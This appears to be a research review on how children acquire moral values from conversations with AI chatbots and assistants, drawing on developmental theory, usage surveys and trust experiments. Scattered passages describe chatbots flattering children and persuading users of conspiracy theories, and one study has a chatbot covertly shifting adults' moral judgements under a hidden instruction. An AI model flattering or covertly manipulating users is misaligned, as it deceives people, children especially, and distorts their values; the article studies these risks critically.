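# Children's moral socialization when AI tutors and assistants are everyday conversational partners

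## How children acquire moral values, and where AI now enters

Moral socialization is the process by which children adopt, revise and act on the moral values of the people and institutions around them. Much of it happens in conversation, as when a parent explains why a toy has to go back, a teacher settles a fight, or a friend complains that telling on someone was mean. Psychologists have studied such conversations for decades, but nearly always between children and other people. Many children now also talk with conversational AI, which includes chatbots such as ChatGPT, voice assistants such as Alexa, AI tutors, talking toys and social robots.

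Suppose a ten-year-old girl is using a chatbot for help with fractions. After finishing the worksheet, she types that her best friend won't speak to her. The chatbot asks what happened, and she writes that she told two classmates one of her friend's secrets, but only because the friend had left her out at lunch. The chatbot replies that being left out hurts and that her anger makes sense. It adds that sharing the secret was still unfair, because her friend had trusted her and probably feels exposed now, and it offers to help write an apology. She changes two words of its draft and sends it. This example is invented but plausible. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article from the Irish online-safety group Children of the Digital Age, describes a similar imaginary pupil who moves from a maths problem to a friend's silence.

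That exchange could affect the girl's values in five ways. She may believe that an act was unfair because the chatbot said so, without working it out herself, which philosophers call relying on moral testimony. The reason it gives may persuade her. She sees an example of an apology and can imitate it next time. She also gets feedback on her own conduct, some of it approving, though a system that approved of whatever she did would be showing sycophancy. And if the conversation comforted her, she may grow attached to the chatbot and take the next quarrel to it instead of to her mother. Parents and friends also influence children through belief, persuasion, imitation, feedback and attachment. One conversation will hardly change a child's character, but a few hundred might. The classic theories are all based on children's dealings with people, but they at least indicate where to look for such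 changes.

### How a value gets from someone else into a child

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, emphasised modelling, in which children watch what others do and what happens as a result, then adjust their own conduct without being instructed. In his best-known experiment, from 1961, preschool children saw an adult attack an inflatable doll, and many later did the same, even repeating the adult's phrases. In a 1965 follow-up, children watched a film in which the attacker was rewarded, punished or neither, and those who saw the punishment copied less. When the experimenter then offered juice and stickers to any child who could show what the attacker had done, the gap between the groups disappeared. The children who had copied less had still learned the behaviour. Similarly, if a child's behaviour doesn't change after talking with a chatbot, that is weak evidence that the child learned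 nothing from it. However, Bandura measured aggression within minutes of the film, and copying an attack on a doll is quite different from acquiring a moral value.

Martin Hoffman distinguished three ways parents respond after a child has hurt someone. They may use force or threats, withdraw affection, or explain how the act hurt the other person, which he called induction. On Hoffman's account, the explanation directs the child's attention to the victim, and the child feels empathy, which becomes guilt once the child sees who caused the distress. The parent has to apply enough pressure to make the child listen, but not so much that the child feels only fear or anger. With repetition, the child remembers the content of the explanations but forgets who gave them. Eventually the child holds the value as their own and acts on it even when nobody is watching, which is called internalization.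 The evidence is only suggestive. Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein reported in 1967 that middle-class twelve- and thirteen-year-olds whose parents favoured induction scored higher on several measures of moral development, but the pattern hardly appeared among the working-class children in the same study. The correlation could also arise because parents explain more to easy children and use more force with difficult ones.

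The chatbot's line about the friend's trust is a clear example of induction, but it lacks most of what surrounds induction at home. The chatbot has only one side of the story and did not see the friend's face. It also cannot press the point, because the girl can close the window. If Hoffman was right that children forget the source of such messages, knowing that "it's only a computer" may protect a child less over time, but this is a conjecture that extends a theory about parents to machines.

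Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow argued in a 1994 paper in *Developmental Psychology* that no discipline technique works equally well for every child and every misdeed. They divided internalization into two steps: the child must perceive the parent's message accurately, then accept it. Accurate perception depends on whether the parent is clear and consistent, speaks at the child's level and signals that the matter is important. Acceptance depends on whether the message seems true and the parent's reaction fair, whether the child feels pushed around, whether the child cares about pleasing this parent, and whether the value seems to come from within. A child can complete the first step without the second, as when teenagers can state their parents' views on church or money accurately but reject them.

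A good language model seems strong on the first step. It can be clear, match its wording to a ten-year-old, and repeat itself as often as anyone likes. Its effect on the second step is harder to predict. A chatbot seldom makes a child feel pushed around, which should help acceptance. But a child also has less reason to want its good opinion, and may doubt that a machine has any standing to judge how friends should treat each other. Experiments on selective trust, meaning children's readiness to believe some sources over others, are relevant to that doubt.

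All of these theorists, including Bandura, thought children take an active part in their moral learning. In a 1990 study, Leon Kuczynski and Grazyna Kochanska followed children from toddlerhood to age five and found that, as they grew older, they flatly refused or ignored their parents less often and negotiated more. Children also reinterpret rules, so they may take a rule against hitting to apply only when someone is looking. A child has more control with a chatbot than with any adult. The girl chose which facts to report and in what order. If she had disliked the answer, she could have retold the story without the secret or asked a different app. Any influence the chatbot has on her depends on these choices, which a study of its replies alone will miss.

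### Three kinds of question inside one quarrel

Elliot Turiel argued in *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983) that children distinguish between kinds of rules. The moral domain covers harmful or unfair acts, such as hitting a classmate. The conventional domain covers local customs and rules, such as not calling a teacher by her first name. Larry Nucci did much to define a third, personal domain of matters that are up to the individual, such as whom to sit with or how to wear one's hair. Researchers tell the domains apart by asking whether an act would still be wrong if there were no rule against it, or if the teacher allowed it. Judith Smetana asked preschool children such questions in 1981. The children thought hitting was wrong with or without a rule, but that leaving the rug at story time was wrong only if the school had a rule about it.

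Families can differ on which acts are moral matters and which are conventions, so the boundary is less settled than the scheme suggests. In a 1993 study, Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked adults and children in Brazil and the United States about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Well-off participants tended to treat these as matters of custom or taste. Poorer participants more often called them wrong everywhere, as the children in Turiel's studies did with hitting.

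The girl's quarrel involves each domain. Telling the secret was a moral matter. Whether an apology can be sent by text or must be made in person is a convention that differs between families. Whether she wants this friend back is personal. An assistant could give sound advice on the moral question and still overstep by presenting one country's etiquette as basic decency, or by steering her out of a friendship when that choice was hers. The differences between domains also limit how far findings can be generalized. Experiments in which children believe a machine about the name of an object do not show that they would believe it about a broken promise.

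### Parents, other adults, peers, and a machine with millions of listeners

In *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), the population geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman described three paths by which traits spread. Vertical transmission runs from parents to children, oblique transmission from other adults such as teachers, and horizontal transmission between peers. Traits that pass only from parents change slowly and leave families different from one another. When one teacher, leader or broadcaster reaches a whole group, change can be quick and the group's members grow more alike. Cavalli-Sforza later examined this case with the anthropologist Barry Hewlett. When Cavalli-Sforza, Feldman and colleagues compared Stanford students with their parents and friends in 1982, students resembled their parents most in religion and politics, though shared genes or a shared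 neighbourhood can also produce such a resemblance.

A chatbot fits none of these paths neatly. Its moral vocabulary comes from text that adults wrote and from choices that adults at a company made about training, so its influence is oblique in origin. It is also one-to-many on a scale no teacher has had, since a company that retrains a model can, within a day, change the advice that millions of children get. Yet it can seem more like a peer. Internet Matters' *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots are* presents a survey of 1,000 UK children, in which 35% of those who use chatbots agreed that it is like talking to a friend. Nor is it certain that chatbots will make children's values more alike. A system that adapts to each user may repeat a child's own opinions, or her family's, back to her in better words, which would harden the differences between households. Whether this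 effect is larger than the pull towards sameness is an empirical question.

Television also reached millions of children from a few studios, and research on its effects on values is the nearest precedent. But unlike a television programme, a chatbot can answer a child's own questions at any hour and fit its replies to what she has just typed. Both general assistants and AI companions (systems marketed for friendship or emotional support rather than mainly for tasks) now offer memory and personalisation, according to *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a report for eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Conversations with chatbots are also usually private. A brother can scoff at a cartoon's moral, and a parent can watch an episode to check its content, but there is usually nobody to overhear a chatbot, and the child next door gets different replies. *How AI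 Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) describes a child who meets a contentious claim on TikTok and sensibly asks a chatbot to check it. The chatbot may correct or reinforce the claim without anyone else knowing.

Herbert and colleagues questioned parents as well as children. Among parents whose child had used an AI assistant, 85% knew about it, compared with 43% of parents whose child had used an AI companion.

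### How many children talk with AI, and what about

The most recent large figures are British. For *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November, the UK communications regulator Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children and their parents in August and September. Of the children, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults. Secondary reports give different age ranges for the 81% figure. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives 11 to 17. Two articles from Children of the Digital Age and a Bangla news report from bdnews24.com (2026) give 8 to 17, and one of the two articles specifies children who use the internet. The wider range is more likely to be correct because it matches the ages Ofcom sampled. Among child users, 35% chat daily and 82% at least weekly, and slightly more than a third of those aged 13 to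 17 have done role-play with a chatbot.

In Australia, Herbert and colleagues surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 between 2 February and 4 March 2026 and found that 78% had used an AI assistant and 8% an AI companion. Use of assistants rose from 64% at ages 10 to 12 to 89% at 16 and 17. One in six of all the children used such tools at least daily. The survey excluded home assistants such as Alexa and Siri, so these figures cover only chatbots built on generative AI. The researchers recruited through an online panel with quotas to match the population, a weaker method than random sampling. In the United States, Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates media for families, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. It found that 86% used AI of some kind, and nearly a quarter of all those surveyed used it every day. More than four in ten had never had a parent talk with them about AI safety.

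Data on younger children come from their parents, and often concern older technology such as voice assistants. In May 2025 the Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 3,054 US parents of children aged 12 and under. Its *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch* reports that 37% said their child used a voice assistant and only 8% a chatbot. THE Journal's *Research* (2025) describes an earlier Common Sense Media survey in which 29% of 1,578 parents of children aged 8 or under said their child had used AI for school-related learning. "AI for learning" is a broader term than "chatbot" and may well include apps that merely adjust their exercises. SSRS's *How parents view AI enabled toys for young children* reports on a December 2025 survey of 1,004 US parents, nearly half of whom had bought or considered an AI-enabled toy for a child of 8 or under. Most did not want the toy to act as a friend,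 but nearly one in five did.

Children's use of AI for homework is weak evidence of moral influence, so it needs to be considered separately from other uses. For Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025. EU Kids Online (2026), a research network, surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 European countries during 2025. In *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 24,132 students in England, mainly aged 11 to 18, who took a school survey between February and May 2025.

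| Survey | Base of the percentages | Schoolwork | Advice or support | Company or chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, as reported by Children of the Digital Age | Chatbot users, 8–17, UK | 53% | – | 9% |
| Herbert and colleagues | Users of assistants or companions, 10–17, Australia | 46% | 33% (what to do in a situation); 22% (feelings or challenges) | 17% |
| Pew Research Center | All teenagers, 13–17, US | 54% | 12% (emotional support or advice) | 16% |
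| EU Kids Online | All respondents, 9–16, Europe | – | 15% (health and fitness advice, or sharing worries) | – |
| Okechukwu and colleagues | All students, mainly 11–18, England | – | 2.7% (mental health support, past year) | – |

Schoolwork is the most common of the three purposes in the table wherever researchers asked about it, though looking things up was slightly more common still. In the UK, 54% of child users asked chatbots questions or explored their interests, according to bdnews24.com, and 57% of the American teenagers in the Pew Research Center survey searched for information. Figures in the advice column range from 2.7% to 33%, probably mostly because the surveys asked different questions. Okechukwu and colleagues suggest that their figure is low partly because the survey asked students where they had gone for mental health support and listed AI among many options, whereas most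 other surveys ask what people do with AI. Their data are also old for this subject. They cite two US surveys of adolescents and young adults in which use of chatbots for mental health advice rose from 13.1% in early 2025 to 19.2% that November. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much the definition alone can change the result. They classified 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from users who were not selected by age, and the share that qualified was 0.21% when they required a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem and 4.90% when they counted any mental health content.

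Whether a product is labelled an assistant or a companion is a poor guide to how children use it. Half of the Australian children who had used a general assistant had used it for something personal or social. Assistant users were more likely than companion users to have sought personal advice (46% against 28%), while companion users more often chatted, role-played or flirted (43% against 28%), though the companion figures come from only 77 children. Children aged 10 to 12 were the most likely to "hang out" with the software, at 21% of users, and those aged 16 and 17 were the most likely to ask it what to do. Some users (12%) had wanted to ask about something private or embarrassing, and 10% had wanted to talk without anyone judging them.

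In England, all but 52 of the 662 students who had turned to AI for mental health support (92%) had also gone elsewhere, so in that group AI mostly added to other sources of support rather than replacing them. It is harder to say whether the same holds for quarrels, lies and broken promises, because the surveys do not count moral questions as a separate category. The closest item on the Australian list is advice about "what to do in a situation", which a third of users, or about a quarter of all the children in the sample, had sought. That item could include moral questions, like that of the girl with the secret, as well as practical ones, like what to do about a lost bus pass.

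## When children believe a machine

Surveys can show how many children ask a chatbot what to do, but not how many believe the answer. Psychologists study belief through experiments on selective trust, in which two sources disagree and a child chooses which to believe. They first used the method to study how young children choose which adults to learn from. Later they replaced one or both adults with a machine informant, a device or program that a child treats as a source of answers. Most of this research concerns words and facts, and most of the machines gave scripted replies.

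### How the experiment works

The usual procedure grew out of studies that Melissa Koenig, Paul Harris and colleagues published in 2004 and 2005. A child of three or four watches two people name things she already knows. One calls a ball a ball and the other calls it a shoe, so she can tell who is accurate. The experimenter then brings out an object the child has never seen and asks which of the two she would like to ask about it. One person calls it a "modi" and the other a "toma", and the experimenter asks the child which name is right. Because the words are invented, her choice has to come from her opinion of the two people. Even three-year-olds tend to side with the one who named the ball correctly.

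*Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment with the same stages, in which Rebecca Stower and colleagues compared children's trust in a robot and a person. When the two were equally reliable, children aged three to six were more likely to trust the robot.

A child asked to choose between two informants has to pick one even if she believes neither, so the procedure measures only which one she trusts more. Some researchers avoid this problem by showing each child a single informant and recording whether she accepts what it tells her.

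### Preschoolers are stricter with machines than with people

In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) tested whether 180 Chinese preschoolers, about four years old on average, would believe a voice assistant, a robot or a person about a new word. Each child met only one of these informants, which had first been either accurate or inaccurate. Children trusted the accurate devices and distrusted the inaccurate ones, but they generally trusted people, including those who had just been wrong.

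Li Xiaoqian and Yow Wei Quin found a similar leniency in Singapore, according to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*. The children learned from a woman and from Nao, a small humanoid robot, and the woman matched her movements to the robot's to keep the comparison fair. Among children aged three to five, the younger half (under about four and a half) were more likely to accept a new label from a person who had made mistakes than from a robot that had. The older half rejected new labels from both.

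Very young children do not seem especially gullible about machines. They may give an adult the benefit of the doubt because adults have usually been right before, or because contradicting one is awkward, and neither reason applies to a device. Children's beliefs about minds also seem to affect whom they trust. Geng and colleagues asked children whether their informant had agency, roughly the capacity to think and act for itself, and the answers explained some of the variation in trust in voice assistants and people. In another Chinese experiment, with 107 children aged four to six, those who were better at reasoning about other minds were less willing to follow a robot, even though it had been the accurate informant.

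This strictness probably protects children less at home than in the laboratory. In an experiment, a child can catch the bad informant because she already knows what a ball is, but she asks a chatbot about things she doesn't know. Some failures are still obvious. When researchers lent smart speakers to 18 families with five- and six-year-olds for two weeks, only half of the answers the children got addressed their questions directly. A fluent wrong answer from a language model is much harder to notice than an answer that misses the question.

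Children could also judge an answer by its reasoning, without knowing whether it is true. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, tested this with 310 American children aged four to six. They first asked each child whether she would rather put a question, such as how fish breathe underwater, to the voice assistant she knew best (Alexa, Siri or Google) or to a person. The person was another child in the first experiment and a teacher in the second. The experimenter then read out an explanation from each, one informative and the other circular. For example, the informative explanation might be that the lights come on because the circuit is complete and electricity can flow, and the circular one that they come on because someone turned on the switch, and it gives us light. The assistant always gave the informative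 explanations for half the children, and the person always did for the other half.

Most children preferred to ask the assistant and side with its explanations over those of a child or a teacher. They tended to rate the assistant's explanations as good even when they were circular, but were evenly divided on a teacher's circular explanations. Haber and colleagues conclude that children seem to ignore the quality of what an assistant tells them, but their second experiment partly contradicts this. Across all five science topics, children sided with the assistant more often when it gave the informative explanations. When the teacher gave them, children were evenly divided over which of the two was better at answering science questions. Six-year-olds also leaned towards the teacher more than four-year-olds did.

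The comparison favoured the machine because it set a familiar assistant against a teacher who was only a picture of somebody "who teaches in your school". To find out which explanation children endorsed, the experimenter asked whose answer they liked, but a child can like an answer without believing it.

### Facts from the machine, personal matters from people

In the early school years, children's choice between trusting a machine and trusting a person begins to depend heavily on the kind of question. *Children's trust in and learning from voice assistants* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2022) compared children aged four and five with children aged seven and eight in two studies of 80 children each. Most came from white, upper-middle-class families. In the first study, the children heard a voice assistant and a person answer factual and personal questions, then chose which one to believe.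 The personal questions were about the experimenter, whom the person had introduced as her friend. In the second study, the children chose which one to ask. The older the children, the more they preferred the assistant for facts and the person for personal information.

This division makes sense, since a voice assistant can look up a fact about an animal but has never encountered the experimenter. But the children's choices of whom to ask were unrelated to what they thought each source could know, and to whether their family owned a voice assistant. They may have learned which questions to ask each source without understanding much about why.

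Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman, summarising their own research in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), report that by about age seven, children often prefer technology to friends, teachers and other adults for science facts, current events and even predictions about the future. Since nobody can look up the future, this last preference suggests that children's confidence in devices extends beyond information a device could have stored.

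Children have usually trusted machines less on social matters than on factual ones. In one experiment, Chinese children aged three to six trusted voice assistants more about the natural world than about social questions. Older pupils seem to make a similar distinction. The Chinese middle-school students in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) highly trusted chatbots for schoolwork because they judged the software faster and more capable than themselves. Some students with mild social anxiety found a chatbot easier to talk to than a person, but the students who had such conversations described them as superficial.

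### A parent in the next room, or ChatGPT

An experiment at Uppsala University in Sweden complicates the expectation that children will save their questions about people for people. Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and two colleagues published it in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026, and SmarterArticles' long blog article *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes it in detail. The experiment is unusually close to a child's situation at home today because it pitted ChatGPT's voice mode against the child's own mother or father.

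The participants were 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds. Each child could talk to a parent in a nearby room by smartphone and to ChatGPT through an iPad. The child first chatted with ChatGPT for about five minutes and then saw a short demonstration of what it could do. The researchers had given ChatGPT the child's name and interests and instructed it to give age-appropriate answers and ask no follow-up questions. Parents were free to answer as they normally would. For each of 21 questions, the child then chose whether to ask the parent or ChatGPT, and only the chosen source replied. The researchers muted the microphones between turns, so parents didn't know when their child had chosen ChatGPT.

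Seven of the questions were factual, such as how far it is to the moon. Seven were personal, such as what the child's first word was. The remaining seven, which the researchers called social inference questions, asked about other people's behaviour, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but doesn't say anything. Within each category, a child scored −7 for always choosing the parent and +7 for always choosing ChatGPT. The average scores were as follows.

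| Age | Factual | Social inference | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | +2.23 | +2.74 | −2.60 |
| Eight | +2.09 | +2.83 | −4.26 |

With seven questions in a category, a score of +2.83 means that children chose ChatGPT for about five questions and the parent for two. The researchers had predicted that children would choose the AI for facts and the parent for personal matters. They made no prediction about social inference, since children might have seen either as the expert. Children chose between the two in much the same way for questions about what another person means as for factual questions, such as those about the moon, and the difference between the social and factual scores was not statistically significant.

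This can be reconciled with the earlier studies if children consider who has had access to the answer. A mother was there for her child's first word, and a friend knows things about the experimenter. But the person who stares and says nothing is no one in particular, so a parent has no inside knowledge and a well-informed machine may seem the better choice. One child in the study said something close to this, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." If this explanation is right, children would turn to a parent more often when the question concerned a real classmate whom the parent had met. The social questions did not test that, and Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch found only a weak link between children's choices and their beliefs about knowledge, which is a reason for caution.

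Astor and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested one AI system on a fairly homogeneous group of children in one university city, and tested the two age groups in separate waves. The children had more time to get used to ChatGPT than to the parent on the phone, and ChatGPT's novelty may have attracted them. The researchers did not ask the children to explain their choices. A child might pick ChatGPT because she thinks it is wiser, because it is fun, or because she would rather not ask her father why someone keeps looking at her. Only the chosen source answered, so no child had to decide between ChatGPT's answer and a parent's.

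None of the three categories was about right and wrong, but moral judgements often depend on social inference. By the age of five or six, children judge an act mainly by what the person intended. If a classmate goes quiet and a chatbot explains the silence as contempt rather than shyness, a child may feel entitled to retaliate. The researchers have a broader worry, that a child who regularly asks AI to explain people may also pick up from it the words and concepts she uses to understand them.

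### Knowing that a machine can be wrong

The Uppsala researchers also asked the children which source knew the most. Of the 70, 51% said the AI, 23% their parents and 26% both equally. Six-year-olds were evenly divided, but only one of the 35 eight-year-olds thought a parent knew more. Still, 82% of the children said the AI could make mistakes, including 94% of the eight-year-olds, which implies about 70% of the six-year-olds.

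The researchers call it a "developmental paradox" that children's trust in AI relative to parents rose with age, as did their awareness of AI's errors. The rise in trust appeared in what children said about who knows most, but hardly in whom they chose to ask. Eight-year-olds chose ChatGPT slightly less often than six-year-olds for facts and only slightly more often for social questions. It is also not very paradoxical to think that a source is sometimes wrong but still the best one available, as adults do with weather forecasts.

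Children's ideas about why a machine gets things wrong are less settled. One six-year-old in the study said that everyone can make mistakes. Another answered, "Yes, he just lied". In a study of 6- to 11-year-olds covered in Live Science's *Many kids are unsure if Alexa and Siri have feelings*, many thought that voice assistants might have feelings or make decisions on their own. Children of the same ages overestimate how intelligent voice assistants are, according to the research review in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026). Human-like design influences younger children more, but older children are more likely to trust what a machine tells them. So telling children that "it's only a computer" could make them less attached to a chatbot without making them less likely to believe it.

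According to the same review, however, school-age children are more sceptical than adults of robots that have made mistakes, and their scepticism grows with age. After lessons on how conversational agents are programmed and where their information comes from, young people said their views of the agents' competence, predictability and honesty had changed. Acting on a change in trust is harder than describing it, though. Children may also be slow to blame the technology, since Girouard and Gelman found that they often hold the user responsible for what happens to information online.

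Mistakes about morality are even harder to detect. A child who knows what a ball is can trust someone less for calling it a shoe. But if a chatbot tells her that a lie was justified, she can check this only against what she and the people around her already believe. A chatbot that agreed with her on easy cases, such as whether hitting is wrong, could earn her trust and then influence her more on a hard one, and a flattering chatbot would earn that trust fastest.

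### Does the trust extend to right and wrong?

The conference abstract *Children's Trust of People and Smart Speakers for Factual Information* describes an experiment on this question designed by Rachel Severson's group at the University of Montana. In it, 128 children aged five to eight watched videos in which two people, one confident and one hesitant, gave different answers, and others in which two smart speakers did the same. One group of children heard factual questions about animals, including which of two had no "toma". The other group heard moral questions. In one, the child had to decide whether an elephant or a giraffe at the zoo should get medicine when both were very sick and there was only enough for one.

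The abstract contains no results. The children chose between two people or between two devices, never between a person and a device, so the design cannot show whether children would rather believe a person or a device. It could show whether a confident tone sways children as much on a moral question as on a factual one, and as much from a device as from a person. This matters because chatbots often sound confident when they are wrong.

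Older research suggests that children may resist moral guidance from a machine. Judith Danovitch and Frank Keil reported in 2008 that children from kindergarten to fourth grade thought a person would be better than a computer at understanding emotions and solving moral dilemmas. But those children were judging a hypothetical machine, years before they could have talked to one that responded sympathetically when they described a quarrel.

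If children think moral advice requires feelings, they might place more trust in a machine that seems to have them. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, tested something close to this with American children aged six to nine. They showed the children pictures of robots that differed only in colour. The "Mind" robot was described as able to remember things and make choices. The "Heart" robot could feel happy, sad or loving, and knew what is nice and what is mean. The "Body" robot could feel hunger and pain. The 96 children in one study judged the Heart robot the nicest and the Mind robot the smartest, and they most wanted to learn from the Mind robot.

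In a further study, 48 children heard the robots give different names to new objects. Another 48 heard that the robots had given different amounts of stickers, toys and cookies to children who had none, and then chose which robot's amount to match. On the names, children aged about seven and a half and over favoured the Mind robot over the Heart robot. On sharing, children had no clear preference between the two at any age, even though the Heart robot supposedly had feelings and knew nice from mean. But the sharing task was a weak test of moral trust, because the items were imaginary and the researchers never told the children how much each robot had given. By eight and a half, children preferred the Mind robot to the Body robot on both tasks, so intelligence did have some influence on sharing.

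An informant's motives matter too, at least to older children. Psychologists in Italy showed two puppet lions to 218 children aged six to ten. One lion knocked over a tower of blocks by accident, and the other tried to smash the tower and failed. The lions then disagreed about an ape they both knew well, first about the colour of its ball and then about whether it was good or bad. At every age, more than nine in ten children believed the well-meaning lion about the ball. On the ape's character, only 58% of the six- and seven-year-olds believed the well-meaning lion, compared with 76% at eight and over 80% at nine and ten. The younger children mostly assumed that the ape was good, whatever the lions said.

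A six-year-old can thus use an informant's intentions to settle a factual question but fail to use them on a moral one. This makes it risky to use the many experiments on factual testimony to infer whether children trust moral testimony. The Italian study is also limited because it concerned a character's goodness, not whether an act was wrong. It also gave the children clear evidence of each lion's motives, whereas a child talking with a chatbot sees only its friendly manner and not the relevant motives, which are those of the company behind it.

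### Asking, believing and adopting

A child can choose a source without believing it. Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021) asked 30 children aged five and six whether they would rather learn about some obscure animals from an Amazon Echo or from a person, and the children preferred the Echo. When the Echo and the person contradicted each other, the children were no more likely to believe one than the other. With so few children, the researchers could have missed a modest difference in belief, but the result is plausible. Asking a smart speaker is quick and fun, and the child loses nothing if the answer is useless. The Uppsala scores are also evidence about asking rather than belief, and a child who put five of the seven social questions to ChatGPT may have doubted some of the replies.

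A child can also come to believe a source she first used for something else. The girl with the secret opened the chatbot to get help with fractions. Leaver (2026) notes in *Who's Raising Our Children* that, in Herbert and colleagues' Australian survey, most teenagers who talked to AI about personal issues had first gone to it for another reason, such as homework, information or entertainment. Experiments that offer a choice between two advisers don't capture this change in use. By the time a quarrel comes up, the chatbot may have given the child many correct answers about fractions, and nobody has shown whether that would make her trust its moral advice more.

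In Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch's first study, children who endorsed an informant's statements were more likely to recall them later. But a child can remember a statement without holding the value behind it. Suppose the girl accepts the chatbot's verdict that telling the secret was unfair. To have adopted the value behind that verdict, she would need to recognise the same wrong when a different friend's secret is at stake, and to keep quiet when telling would make her popular and nobody would find out. Selective trust experiments do not observe children in such situations, and a child gives up nothing by agreeing with an informant.

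Philosophers have a related concern about moral testimony. Alison Hills argued in 2009 that a person who accepts on a friend's word that eating meat is wrong may know that it is wrong without understanding why. Such a person would struggle to judge similar cases alone. By the same argument, a verdict without reasons from a trusted chatbot would give the girl little to use in her next quarrel, even if the verdict was right and she remembered it.

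Children do start out by accepting moral rules from their parents before they understand the reasons, though. A toddler learns that biting is wrong well before she can explain why, and she picks up the reasons over years of similar incidents and conversations. A chatbot could also give reasons, and a child could find one convincing without trusting the chatbot.

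## How conversation with AI changes moral judgements

In a moral conversation, a chatbot can state a verdict, argue for it, or ask questions that lead the user to reach one. It could tell the girl who shared her friend's secret that she was unfair. It could explain that her friend had trusted her, or ask her who else knows now and how her friend will find out. Any of these might lead the girl to type that she was wrong, but typing it does not mean she has formed a lasting value.

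If she has only the verdict, she faces the difficulty Hills raised about moral testimony, and can't work out what to do when, say, a friend confides that someone at home hits her. Repeated verdicts might gradually teach her the pattern, but only if they are consistent. Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, retold dilemmas in different ways while keeping the underlying conflict the same. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the models' judgements stayed the same after superficial changes but flipped when the point of view changed. The girl and her friend could each describe the same quarrel to the same chatbot from her own point of view and get opposite answers.

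If an AI gives a child a reason to keep a secret, such as one about trust, she can apply it to other secrets too. It will guide her only if she understands it and still finds it convincing when telling would make her popular. Bad arguments can also convince people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), language models discussed conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans and could substantially raise belief in them as well as lower it. Models told to give only accurate information were much worse at promoting conspiracies. That instruction would probably help less with moral arguments, which can mislead through emphasis without containing a false statement.

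When a chatbot asks questions, the child does more of the reasoning, so the conclusion is more likely to feel like her own. For the value to last, she would have to start asking herself such questions without the chatbot. But whoever asks the questions also chooses which considerations come up. A chatbot could ask "Hadn't she left you out first?" or "How does she feel now?" without stating an opinion, but the two questions steer the child toward opposite conclusions.

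### A chatbot with a hidden aim

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used questions in this way with 53 young adults in Hong Kong, whose average age was just under 23. Each participant read eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, or a player passing the ball only to close friends. Participants rated how immoral each act was and how much punishment it deserved, both from 1 to 9. After each scene they talked with a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies, and then rated the scene again.

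For four of the scenes, the chatbot discussed the scene under a hidden instruction to lower the participant's immorality rating if the first rating was above 5 and raise it if the first rating was below 5. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. It mainly used questions and comparisons, bringing up pressure on the wrongdoer when it aimed for leniency and irreversible harm when it aimed for strictness. For the other four scenes, a control chatbot discussed a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenes again. Their average immorality ratings were as follows.

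| Scenes | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot aimed for strictness (26 participants) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot aimed for leniency (47 participants) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 participants) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Psychologists often measure such changes in standard deviations, using Cohen's d, and consider 0.8 large. For strictness, d was 1.58 just after the conversation and above 2 two weeks later. For leniency, it was 0.83 and then 1.05. The immediate and later ratings did not differ significantly for either strictness or leniency, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as strengthening over time.

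These figures may partly reflect regression to the mean. The first rating decided the direction, so the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Someone who gives a scene an 8 in a harsh moment will probably rate it lower next time, with or without a conversation. The control average in the table can't show this drift, because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel each other out.

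Teng and colleagues therefore split the control scenes by whether the first rating was above or below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly during the five-minute chat, whereas the ratings of the discussed scenes did, so regression to the mean does not explain the immediate shift. (For leniency, the comparison only just reached significance, at p = 0.045.) But over the next two weeks, ratings of the control scenes that had started above 5 also fell (p = 0.005), and ratings of those that had started below 5 rose slightly. Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect persisted because the ratings of the discussed scenes held steady over the same period. If the control ratings were catching up, though, the gap that the chatbot had opened may have been closing. Comparing the discussed scenes with matching control scenes from the first rating to the last would settle this, but the paper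 reports no such test. There is therefore fairly good evidence of an immediate change, but only weak evidence that it lasted.

The control conversations also never discussed the scenes. Thinking about a manager's motives for five minutes might moderate anyone's opinion, whatever the chatbot was trying to do. A better comparison would have been a chatbot that discussed the scenes without trying to change people's judgements.

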